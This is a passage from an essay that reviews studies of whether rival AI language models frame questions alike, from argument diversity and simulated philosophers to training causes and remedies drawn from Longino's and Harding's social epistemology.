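where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. $H$ is 0 if all nine work on the same family and about 3.2 if each works on a different one. Left to choose for themselves, the agents soon crowded into a few families. When each agent started with a different research direction, the variety lasted, and the team progressed faster and got a better final result.

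All nine agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, so the experiment doesn't show that rival models converge. Since the agents could read one another's findings, some of the crowding may have been a sensible response to what was working. They also converged on methods for answering a question that people had set. Assigning the agents different directions helped, but whoever lists the directions can include only those they have thought of.

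Tang and Yang's *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) comes closer to testing how AI models choose questions. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five language models and five ways of organizing the work, from a single prompt to a tournament between competing hypotheses. Each run began with five related papers and an instruction to propose something new. They compared the ideas with human papers using software that places texts with similar meanings close together.

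| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

Using different models helped little. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, still closer together than the human papers. GPT-5.4, the only one of the five models without open weights, produced the narrowest range, at 0.518. These differences are modest. The second row probably exaggerates the gap, because its human papers all cite a starting paper, and a scientist can cite a paper for its method while working on something quite different.

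Tang and Yang also had a model compare each idea with the five starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas contained a research question that the papers lacked, while 90.4% contained a new method. So the agents, although told to propose novel ideas, mostly proposed new ways to answer existing questions. Human scientists also spend much of their time on established questions, so the 10.5% is hard to judge without a comparable figure for them. The agents raised new questions much more often in sociology and business, perhaps because events in those fields keep creating new ones.

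*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) sorts ideas by the kind of gap they identify and the kind of contribution they propose. Models from different families covered a narrower range than human researchers and favoured ideas that combine or synthesize existing work. The paper points out that each idea may look new and sensible even when the set as a whole is narrow. A scientist who asks one model for one idea therefore cannot notice the narrowness, and a second model that favours the same kinds of idea may not reveal it either.

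These experiments measure what AI systems propose, which may differ from what scientists who use them go on to study. In *Nature* in 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues reported that AI tools expand scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science. The narrowing could happen without a model suggesting anything, if the tools work best where data are plentiful and scientists move towards questions that suit the tools. Scientists who adopt AI may also have been working on popular subjects already. A scientist who drops a question because no tool suits it usually publishes nothing about it, so journal readers can't tell whether people found the question uninteresting or inconvenient.

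## Do today's models frame questions alike?

Today's leading models frame many questions alike, more so than human writers do. The best evidence concerns the reasons they give. Models from different companies will argue for opposite conclusions, but they draw on fewer arguments than people do. The evidence about how models organize philosophical disagreement is much weaker, and a striking 2025 claim about how similar their answers are turned out to rest on a poor measure.

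### Five models join a newspaper debate

In a feature called Room for Debate, *The New York Times* published short essays by several invited writers on the same question. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim and colleagues collected 195 of these debates, containing 1,039 human essays, and gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. Another model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged whether any two arguments in a debate were substantially the same. On 100 test pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

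An argument is unique if no other argument in its group is substantially the same. Large groups contain more chances for a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated how many arguments would be unique in a random sample of fixed size:

$$U_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of arguments in the group, $d_i$ is the number of others that match argument $i$, and $m$ is the sample size, which was at most five. Suppose two of nine writers make the same argument and we draw five of the nine. If one of the two is drawn, there is a 50% chance that the other is not, so each counts as half unique. A writer whose argument nobody else makes counts as fully unique.

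By this measure, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In 61 forums from the magazine *Boston Review*, where the essays are about 1,150 words long, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced answers in favor of keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others said that ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures, that religious purification is a search for the sacred, or that the suburban struggle against mess is futile. The models' answers were all about how much hygiene is enough, while some of the people asked what cleanliness is for.

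The gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. Editors usually choose panelists who will say different things, and nine people chosen at random might have repeated one another more. Kim and colleagues also asked each model the same question several times and kept only its most typical argument, which removed occasional odd answers, but they counted every human essay. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the result. In six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, most of them too recent for at least some of the models to have learned from, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models' arguments.

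### Both sides, half the reasons

A user who notices that models agree can ask them for variety. Kim and colleagues asked each model to write a set of essays at once and to vary the claims, support and structure as widely as possible. On the 97 questions with two clear sides, the models then split almost exactly as the people had.

| | Human writers | Models given only the question | Models asked to vary |
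|---|---|---|---|
| Essays that support the proposition | 49.7% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Essays that take a strong stand on either side | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |
| Unique supporting reasons among essays with the same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |

(The figures for supporting reasons come from only 16 debates, because people and models rarely settled on the same main argument.)

The models' essays divided for and against the proposition as the human essays did, but each model's essays covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct main arguments in the human essays. All five models together covered 73.9%, and missed mostly the rarer arguments. This comes close to a direct test of whether varied conclusions can conceal a narrow framing, because the question stayed the same and counting only how many essays supported the proposition would not have revealed the missing arguments.

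When the models were asked for variety, between 40% and 52% of each model's main arguments matched nothing the human writers had said. Gemini's essays also repeated one another less than the human essays did (82.4% of its arguments were unique, against 61.9% for people). But the models often found the same new arguments. In a debate about what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, all five argued that the movement of tech workers into government is a necessary corrective. In a debate about veganism, all five said that it can't be good for everyone until plant-based food is accessible to all. No human writer had made either argument.

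The Silicon Valley debate also contains something close to a corrective answer. One writer replied that the industry's influence is no different in kind from that of other innovative industries, and that the government should stop fixating on the novelty of tech lobbying. The writer is denying that there is a special influence to weigh up. None of the five models made this argument, even when asked to vary their answers. This is only one example, and the measure doesn't separate corrective answers from direct ones, so we can't tell from it how often models miss corrective answers.

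### What opponents have in common

The most relevant comparison is between essays that reach opposite conclusions, which Kim and colleagues made in 26 debates with strong essays on both sides. About 6.5% of supporting reasons overlapped when two people disagreed, compared with 12.7% when two model-written essays did. The uncertainty ranges do not quite overlap (4.0% to 9.0% for people, 9.9% to 15.8% for models), so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

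They also had a model sort the reasons that opponents shared. Claims about what a term covers made up 17% of the 437 overlapping pairs from the models, compared with 5% of the 60 from people. The difference is consistent with opposing models using words in the same way more often than opposing people do, but the figure for people represents only three pairs.

If only equivalent reasons count as overlap, and not very similar ones, the overlap between opponents falls to 0.7% for models and 0.5% for people. The measure also counts only what the essays state, so an assumption that both sides find too obvious to write down would add nothing to the 12.7%.

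The order of points in the essays also hints at a common framing. After a paragraph supporting its argument, a model's essay turned to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the human essays. People more often went on supporting their claim. A writer who moves quickly to proposals is treating the question as one about what to do. Suppose the student with the dying relative asks why she finds it so hard to be honest. Two models with this habit might give her conflicting plans without either answering her question.

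### Models playing philosophers

The newspaper debates are mostly about policy and everyday life, whereas Shi and Haupt studied philosophy. They collected the public profiles of 277 professional philosophers and their answers to questions from the PhilPapers Survey. They then asked seven models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer 100 questions as each philosopher would, given that philosopher's university, doctorate and specialisms.

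The philosophers simulated by the models varied less in their answers than the real ones. On a five-point scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the variance of answers to a question averaged 0.062 for the real philosophers and 0.026 to 0.043 for the simulated ones, depending on the model. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25, or one step on the scale, for the real philosophers and 0.16 to 0.21 for the simulated ones. Claude gave every simulated philosopher the same answer to ten of the questions.

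But a model that impersonates a philosopher isn't stating its own view, and even a perfect impersonator would probably have produced too little variety. Let $X$ be a philosopher's profile and $Y$ the answer. The total variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The term $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])$ is the disagreement between philosophers with different profiles, and $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)]$ is the disagreement among philosophers with the same profile. Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so two philosophers with identical profiles would get identical answers. Even a model that predicted the average view for every profile correctly would therefore miss all the disagreement among philosophers with the same profile.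 That disagreement is large because profiles predict views poorly. In the full PhilPapers Survey, the strongest correlation between a feature of someone's profile and a view was 0.29.

The models' mistakes about profiles are more informative than the low variance. GPT-5.1 linked specializing in the philosophy of biology to the biological view of personal identity, roughly the view that a person is a living organism, with a correlation of 0.93. The full survey found no significant link. All seven models made specialists in ancient philosophy much more likely than others to accept Aristotle's account of practical reason. The gap averaged 69 percentage points, compared with 26 in the survey. Models from rival companies seem to have learned the same stereotype.

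Shi and Haupt also used principal component analysis to look for the axes along which philosophers disagree. The method finds answers that tend to go together, such as physicalism about the mind and atheism. The table lists the five questions or positions that contributed most to the main axis for the philosophers and for two of the models.

| Human philosophers | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
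| True contradictions | Dualism about consciousness | Functionalism about consciousness |
| Philosophical progress | Belief or credence | Dualism about consciousness |
| Possible worlds | Non-physicalism about the mind | Cosmological argument for God |
| Mind uploading | Mind uploading | Non-physicalism about the mind |
| Other minds | Analysis of knowledge | Ontological argument for God |

The human axis covers logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind. The two models' axes are weighted towards consciousness and share two positions. If this is right, models group questions that sound alike, while philosophers' views are connected in less obvious ways.

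The human side of the comparison is shaky, though, because 80.9% of the philosophers' answers were missing. A typical philosopher had answered 19 of the 100 questions. If they had skipped questions at random, the number who answered any particular pair would be about

$$277 \times 0.191^2 \approx 10.$$

A correlation calculated from ten people is typically off by about 0.3, so much of the pattern in the human answers may be noise, and even a model that matched real philosophers exactly could look very different from that pattern. The paper lists the five leading questions on the human axis twice, and the two lists share only two questions, which is a sign of this noise. The study is decent evidence that models share stereotypes of philosophers but poor evidence about the axes, and it doesn't directly test whether models stating their own views would disagree along the same lines as one another.

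### How similar are two answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, set out to measure convergence on the requests that people really send to chatbots. They chose 100 open-ended ones and collected 50 replies to each from 25 models. Software turned every reply into a list of numbers, and they scored the similarity of two replies $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

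$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Replies by different models to the same request had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Models also shared exact wording. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began part of a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most of the replies compared it to a river or, less often, a weaver.

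Two replies to the same request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a language and often a length. In September 2026, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* reported the similarity of pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas. The median was 0.72 when clustering software identified the pairs, and 0.70 when a model did so by reading each reply and naming its main idea. So when two models average 0.71, their replies may be no more alike than replies with different ideas normally are. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of their paper that the comparison with unrelated requests only gives a sense of the scale.

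Some of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of reply pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas. However, the 61.2% comes from repeated replies by the same model, so it is stronger evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models give similar replies.

The metaphors are better evidence of agreement between rivals, because a model can sort them by content without any similarity score. In the reassessment, 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the replies mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% of replies from 43 models in the original study. The weaver appeared in 13.6% of the newer models' replies and 3.3% of the original ones. One idea dominated and the others were rare, so there had never really been two groups.

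However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and nobody knows how many people would also choose a river, an image at least as old as Heraclitus. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tried rewording the request, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective rewordings, the share of classifiable replies that gave the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. A user may be able to steer models away from the obvious answer without getting many more ideas.

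### Name a tree

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoided similarity scores by asking for single words. He gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each one eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of those for tools. In 28 categories, a single word accounted for at least 80% of the answers. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

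Unlike the studies of metaphors, the census has a human comparison, because psychologists have recorded which members of a category people name. Parikh found the models' answers more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories he could compare. Orange and tomato, which people often give second, were mostly missing from the models' answers.

The models' second choices converge as well. When naming a condiment, the models usually said ketchup, and 91% of their other answers were mustard. Similarly, in the debate about Silicon Valley, the models moved away from the human arguments and converged on the same new one. A student who asks several models for a less obvious way to think about her problem may get the same suggestion from all of them.

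Parikh scored every model on how unusual its answers were. An answer that matches a share $p$ of the other models' answers contributes roughly $-\log_2 p$ bits, and a model's score is the average over its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, which is what a model would get if each of its answers matched half of the other models' answers. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest, 5.30, which corresponds to about one match in forty. The 87 models from major developers were slightly more concentrated than the whole group. As with shared wrong answers, the models that people are most likely to consult are among the least likely to differ.

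The census measures which option models give first, which affects what gets onto a list. But naming a tree isn't the same as framing a question, and "oak" isn't a mistake. Convergence may also be weaker on abstract subjects. When asked for a virtue, the models most often said honesty, but only 23% of the time, one of the lowest shares for any leading answer. The answer format also matters for some categories. When asked for a painter, the models most often named Picasso if they had to reply in one word and Vincent van Gogh if they could write freely.

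### Why models converge

One proposed cause is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Parikh tested the simplest version of this idea, that models favour common words. Potato is a more common word than carrot, yet 92% of the vegetables named were carrots and almost none were potatoes. If models had chosen from the available answers in proportion to how often the words occur, the leading answer would have taken 12% on average, but it took 63%. Shared text could still be the cause, because a model can learn from it that an oak is a typical tree as well as how often people write "oak". Parikh cites two other groups that examined open models stage by stage. Both argue that later training brings out a pattern the model had already picked up from raw text. Shared text is therefore a plausible cause, with some direct support.

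Fine-tuning is another proposed cause, and it has the most evidence. It usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, developers adjust it towards the replies that people, or programs that predict people's preferences, rate more highly. Parikh found that models with little fine-tuning gave the most unusual answers. When he followed three open models through the stages, supervised fine-tuning moved them furthest towards other models' answers, and later stages changed little.

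That weakens the common suggestion that preference training is to blame, though there is some evidence for it. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators on the newspaper essays. Two were programs trained to predict human preferences, two were standard methods for having one model judge another's work, one scored the quality of arguments and one scored creative writing. In 102 debates, they compared essays whose main argument appeared in other essays with those whose main argument didn't. All six evaluators favoured the common arguments, in 59% to 75% of the debates, and only one of the twelve comparisons could easily be due to chance. When a person and a model had made the same argument, five of the six also preferred the model's essay in at least 89% of the debates.

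Developers who train models with evaluators like these will reward common arguments. But this experiment trained no models, so it shows the incentive and not its effect. The evaluators' preference may also be justified, because an argument that several writers reach separately may be better.

Shi and Haupt trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers that real philosophers had given in 2009, using direct preference optimization, a kind of preference training that works from pairs of better and worse answers. The model's answers became 8.6% less varied by one measure, and it ended up giving the same answer for every simulated philosopher on 15 of the questions. However, the overall strength of the links between its answers became more like that of real philosophers. The study used one small model and 3,434 examples, so it shows that preference training can reduce variety, but not that it usually does.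 Parikh cites another study that uses a different measure and traces the loss of variety to preference training. The two stages may matter to different degrees for different kinds of answer.

Models may also learn from one another, though this has the least support of the proposed causes. Developers can train a model on another model's replies, and the web now contains a lot of model-written text. Jiang and colleagues mention both shared data and this kind of contamination, but they call the causes unclear and didn't test them. The best evidence for models learning from one another comes from within companies. Parikh found that models in the same family share rare answers more often than their general habits would predict, although no single pair of models stood out. If rival companies' models were steadily learning from one another, newer releases should be closer to the rest. GPT, Gemini,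 Grok and Qwen did become more conventional over successive releases, but some recent Claude models have become less so, and Parikh found no general trend after accounting for model size.

All three causes would affect every major developer, so competition does little to remove them. A company that wanted its model to frame questions differently would have to pay for different text, example replies or evaluators, and users may not notice the difference.

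### Variety is not accuracy

More varied models aren't necessarily better. Kim and colleagues warn that they measured diversity, not quality. Phi-4 had the most unusual answers in the census, but a few of them were mistakes, such as naming a barometer as a kind of weather. Parikh checked 22 answers that only Phi-4 had given and found that 15 were correct.

Variety in conclusions limits accuracy. If five models give five incompatible answers, at most one is right, so their average accuracy can't exceed 20%. If all five agree, their average accuracy could be 0% or 100%. A reader who wants to follow one model's advice has no reason to prefer a panel that disagrees.

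Different reasons, unlike conflicting conclusions, can all be sound. If one model tells the student that her relative asked for the truth, another that the relative has an estranged brother to make peace with, and a third that the nurses already know, all three can be right. The models in the newspaper debates varied their conclusions as instructed, so some of the essays had to be mistaken. The variety they lacked was mostly in their reasons, and they could have added it without becoming less accurate.

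## What else could reveal a shared framing?

Critics who don't share a framing can reveal it, and so can a procedure that opens the framing itself to dispute. The philosopher of science Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, explains why a community usually can't reveal its own framing. She starts from the idea that data support a theory only with the help of background assumptions. Suppose researchers find that people with more of a certain hormone tend to behave in a certain way. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if hormones drive the processes they appear in and aren't by-products of them. Two teams can argue about the size of the effect while both take that assumption for granted.

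Scientists will notice and object to a colleague's odd assumption, but not if they all share it. Longino adds that a shared assumption may even gain strength, because it has survived among people known for criticizing each other well. For the same reason, someone who has watched two models attack each other's arguments for an hour may trust whatever the models didn't challenge.

### Do competing models meet Longino's conditions?

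In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino lists four things a community needs if criticism is to correct its beliefs.

1. Public forums in which people can criticize evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Uptake, which means that the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Tolerating dissent isn't enough.
3. Public standards that show which criticisms are relevant, and that people can criticize in turn.
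4. Equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from discussion among all the relevant perspectives and not from political or economic power.

Rival models partly meet the first condition. Anyone can paste one model's reply into another, but the exchange usually stays in that person's chat. The closest thing to a forum is published research on models' answers.

AI models mostly don't carry a lost argument into later conversations. When Claude Opus 4.1 conceded the argument about moral realism to GPT-5, the concession lasted only as long as the conversation. Developers can change a model's views in a later version, but a lost argument doesn't oblige them to.

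The models meet the third condition almost too well. They judge arguments by much the same standards, such as whether a theory fits our reactions to particular cases, and they seldom dispute the standards themselves. They do badly on the fourth condition, which is that nobody may arbitrarily exclude a point of view. Longino doesn't mean by this that untrained people should have an equal say about everything. But a few companies choose the text and the training methods for the models that most people consult, so agreement among those models may be due as much to market share as to argument.

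The philosopher Louise Antony objects that talking to other people can strengthen a bias as easily as remove it. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, replies that Longino set conditions because she never recommended just any conversation. That is a fair defence of her theory, but it doesn't help someone reading a dispute between chatbots, where most of those conditions aren't met. Wylie (2006), in *When Difference Makes a Difference*, describes a deeper doubt from Miriam Solomon, who thinks that deliberation itself encourages groupthink, citing a promising theory of smell that most scientists ignored.

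Longino's remedy for assumptions that a whole community shares is criticism from other communities. She admits that the right critics may be too far away, in space or time, to reach.

### Starting from other people's lives

Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, agrees that ordinary scientific methods can't detect values that nearly all scientists hold. She says that research currently challenges those values only by luck. She proposes that researchers start from the lives of marginalized people, because their situation raises questions that people in more comfortable positions don't think to ask. She doesn't claim that marginalized people are always right, or even that the answers lie in their lives.

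One of her examples comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women do most of the work of looking after other people's bodies, which frees men for other work. The better women do it, the less those men notice that it is work. Someone who starts from men's lives may think caring comes naturally to women, while someone who starts from women's lives will ask why society assigns them the job and how that affects the economy and the family.

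Wylie describes a case in which such a starting point led to a new explanation. Scholars once attributed the small number of women who rose in the sciences to either open discrimination or the women's own choices. Two researchers could have argued for years about which mattered more without considering a third explanation. Kristina Rolin credits women who worked in scientific institutions with revealing one, which was that colleagues and institutions sidelined them in subtle ways that nobody had counted as discrimination.

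Longino also criticizes Harding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, she argues that standpoint theorists can't say which standpoints deserve special trust without arguing in a circle. To know that nurses see a deathbed more clearly than doctors do, we would already need to know what a clear view of it looks like. This is a serious objection to letting a standpoint settle an answer, but a much weaker one to using a standpoint only as a source of questions, because anyone can judge whether a question bears on the decision, whoever raised it.

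The student who wonders whether to lie to her dying relative could apply Harding's advice. Both models treat the relative as the person who will hear the truth or the lie. A nurse who washes the relative every morning might ask whether she has already guessed the truth, and who she would like to have with her. The student would do better to ask a nurse than to tell a model to answer as one, because models produced stereotypes when Shi and Haupt told them to answer as particular philosophers.

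### Models that learned from other books

Language models may make it possible to consult some of Longino's distant critics. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, point out that modern models are closely related because they all learned from the web, directly or through other models' output. They trained a model called talkie on 260 billion tokens (words and parts of words) of English text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels.

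In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text published before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one trained on Classical Chinese.

These models differ from modern ones, but they also contain much less knowledge. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice science questions that each of three such models answered correctly in Luo and colleagues' tests. Most of the questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

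| Model | Latest text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 |

Some questions are unfair to a model whose training text ends in 1930. Levine and colleagues built a modern twin of talkie, with the same design but trained on web text, and found that removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the knowledge gap between the two. A weak critic can still be useful if Mill was right that Rousseau's views, though more mistaken than the prevailing opinion of his day, contained truths it lacked.

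A more serious problem is that modern assumptions return when developers turn such a model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's replies, then trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this shapes its behaviour. After this process, a smaller version of talkie answered in listicles.

Luo and colleagues took much stricter precautions. They trained TypewriterLM on replies that used only words from a particular pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand replies, which people then checked for anachronisms. A version of TypewriterLM trained on those thousand examples wrote the questions for 287,860 more. A modern framing could therefore have entered through the questions, even though the wording of the replies comes from old text.

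These projects mostly test what the models know and whether later facts have leaked in. They don't yet show whether such a model would raise an ethical question that modern models miss. Talkie and its twin would be good for testing this because they differ only in their training text. Researchers could have both continue the opening of the same essay on a moral problem, then ask readers to list what each continuation takes for granted.

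A model trained on old text has blind spots of its own. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from old books in Harvard's library, so it has no term for sexual harassment and has presumably absorbed views about race and sex that few people now defend. It is most likely to help reveal assumptions that took hold recently. Anscombe complained about English moral philosophers since Sidgwick, whose main work appeared in 1874, and much of TypewriterLM's text is older than that. It might include an absolute ban on lying among the serious options, which would show the student that modern models had left out that option, but not whether the ban is right.

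Models from other countries are easier to consult, but they may not be very different. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge*, collected 1.7 million replies from 27 models on 155 topics, including people and events from 12 countries. They broke the replies into separate claims, grouped claims that meant the same, and calculated the effective number of different claims:

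$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. Ten equally common claims score 10. If one claim makes up 91% of the total and nine others make up 1% each, the score is only 1.6.

Variety rose over three years in most of the model families, which supports the argument from competition. But every model scored lower on variety than the first 40 pages of a Google search, and larger models tended to score lower than smaller ones. On topics specific to a country, the models' knowledge matched the English Wikipedia more closely than the Wikipedia in the local language. If Korean or Danish users ask about their own country's history, every model may therefore give them the account found in English-language sources.

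### What one independent person adds

Human philosophers are the critics we already have, and the value of one who works independently is easy to calculate. Go back to the five models with a common source, which are all wrong at once on about 10% of questions. Now add a person who is wrong 20% of the time, as each of the models is, but whose errors have nothing to do with theirs. The chance that everyone is wrong falls to

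$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02.$$

If she asks one of the models first on half the questions and adopts its answer, the figure rises to

$$0.10 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.06.$$

The philosopher still seems to offer a second opinion, but two thirds of the remaining shared errors now come from her habit of consulting a model. Real philosophers aren't fully independent of the models either, since the models learned from their books. The calculation also assumes that somebody recognizes the right answer when she gives it. Even so, the result gives philosophers a reason to write down their own view of a problem before they consult a model.

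### Denying the assumptions one at a time

A reader who can't find an outside critic can try to do the critic's work. The procedure has four steps.

1. Set out the rival answers.
2. List what they seem to take for granted, and keep each item that would force every side to withdraw or rewrite its answer if it were false.
3. Deny each item in turn, and describe how the problem would then look.
4. Look for a separate reason to accept any denial that seems promising.

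The last step is the hardest, and it is necessary because Ramsey's maxim doesn't say which shared assumption to reject.

Personal identity is a good test because a philosopher has actually rejected the crucial shared assumption. The question is what would make some future person me. One model might say I am a living organism, so I go where the living body goes. Another might say it depends on my memories and character, and a third that I am something over and above both, such as a soul. The PhilPapers Survey offers roughly these three options. The table lists some assumptions the three answers usually share, along with philosophers who have rejected each one.

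| Shared assumption | What follows from denying it | Who denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Will that person be me?" always has a yes or no answer | Some cases have no answer, just as there may be none about whether a revived club is the old club | Derek Parfit |
| What matters to me about the future is whether I will be there | Something else matters, and it usually comes along with identity | Derek Parfit |
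| One living body contains one person | Two people may share a body for years before they separate | David Lewis |
| Our reactions to imaginary cases are good evidence | We should study real patients instead | Kathleen Wilkes |

Parfit defended the second denial in *Reasons and Persons* with a story about surgery. My body is dying, and so are the brains of my two identical brothers. Surgeons put half of my brain into each brother's body, and both people wake up with my character and what seem to be my memories. Call them Left and Right. If I am both of them, then

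$$\text{me} = \text{Left} \ \text{ and } \ \text{me} = \text{Right} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{Left} = \text{Right},$$

which is false, since they are two people who could play tennis with each other. Nothing makes me one of them and not the other, so it seems that I am neither. But if the operation on the right side had failed, most people would say that I had survived as Left. My relation to Left is the same in both cases, and Parfit asks how a double success can be a failure. He concludes that the psychological connection with Left is what I should care about, even when Left isn't me.

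The argument relies mostly on premises that the first two models could accept. They agree that two people are not one person, and many who think identity follows the brain would agree that someone can survive with half of it. A believer in souls can reply that the soul went to one of the two people. Lewis replied that there were two people all along, so identity still matters. Mark Johnston thought that one bizarre case shouldn't change how we care about the future in ordinary ones. Parfit's denial is still disputed, but it added a question missing from the original dispute, about what I have reason to care about in a future person.

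Longino applied the same procedure to her own field. Philosophers who defended science as rational were deadlocked with sociologists who traced its results to social causes. She argues that both sides assumed nothing can be both rational and social. Without that assumption, criticism among scientists can be both, and her four conditions specify what this requires.

The procedure works best on presuppositions and vocabulary. Denying that a list of options is complete doesn't produce the missing option, and no list of shared assumptions will include an unasked question. The procedure can also miss errors that show up only when one denies two assumptions together, and ten assumptions make 45 pairs to check. Models can help by drafting a list of assumptions in a minute. But models that learned from the same books will probably leave out the same items, so the reader should write her own list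 before she looks at theirs.

### Leaving the models to talk

It would be much less work if models found their shared assumptions by talking among themselves, but in one experiment their conversations soon stopped reaching new subjects. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or goal. The models kept using new words, but on a scale where 0 means the same content, the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 away from the first ten. Reddit discussions matched to the models' conversations by topic and length ranged more widely.

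The researchers tried thirteen ways to widen the conversation, including mixing models from different companies, making a model less likely to agree, and raising the randomness of its word choices. None worked reliably. At the highest randomness, one model used 36 times as many different words as at the lowest, but the range of its content fell. Training a model to vary its output made separate conversations differ more, but only because each broke down into a different kind of nonsense. In four model families they examined closely, the conversations shifted from statements towards questions, so models can ask more questions without widening the conversation.

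The results don't rule out a benefit from mixing models from different companies. Each condition had only three runs, so a modest benefit could easily have been missed. The conversations also had no set topic, whereas a dispute about moral realism should stay on its subject. But conversations in which a model talked to itself levelled off in much the same way, which suggests that the other speakers added little.

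An experiment from December 2025 seems to support the opposite conclusion. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, studied what happens when models learn from text that models wrote. They split a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or sixteen copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its share and wrote new text. Hodel and West then pooled and shuffled the new text, divided it among the copies, and repeated the process ten times. After each round they measured how well the copies predicted real Wikipedia text.

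A single model did best at first and then deteriorated quickly. A group of four did best on average over all ten rounds. The group of sixteen began badly but improved, and the best group size grew with the number of rounds. The copies had started from different text, so one could still learn from what another wrote.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Hodel and West's test measures how well a group of models keeps what human writers put into the original text, so a group could keep every assumption in that text and score perfectly. Their result is a good reason to want many different models, since variety slows the loss of what people already know, but it doesn't suggest that the models would discover what those people overlooked.

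### Testing one framing with another

All these remedies use one framing to judge another, and a sceptic may say that they only replace one set of assumptions with another. Philip Kitcher similarly objected that Longino's account leaves no basis for judgement beyond what a community accepts. Wray answers that Longino lets convention decide how we classify things, but not which descriptions are right once we have chosen our categories.

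We can also test part of a framing without standing outside every framing. Longino says that people can criticize a standard by holding others constant for the time being. Parfit held constant the logic of identity and a common judgement about surviving with half a brain, and used them against a third belief. Someone could later hold that belief constant and use it to test one of the other two. The sceptic is right that an assumption every available test relies on would go untested, and nobody has a remedy for that.

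### Framings that are shared because they are right

Most shared assumptions are true. If two models argue about who won a battle, both assume that it took place, and it usually did. Suppose ten assumptions lie behind a dispute and one is false. A reader denies each in turn, and her verdict on whether it is false is right 80% of the time. On average she will condemn 0.8 of the false assumptions and 1.8 of the nine true ones, so the chance that a condemned assumption is really false is

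$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 1.8} \approx 0.31.$$

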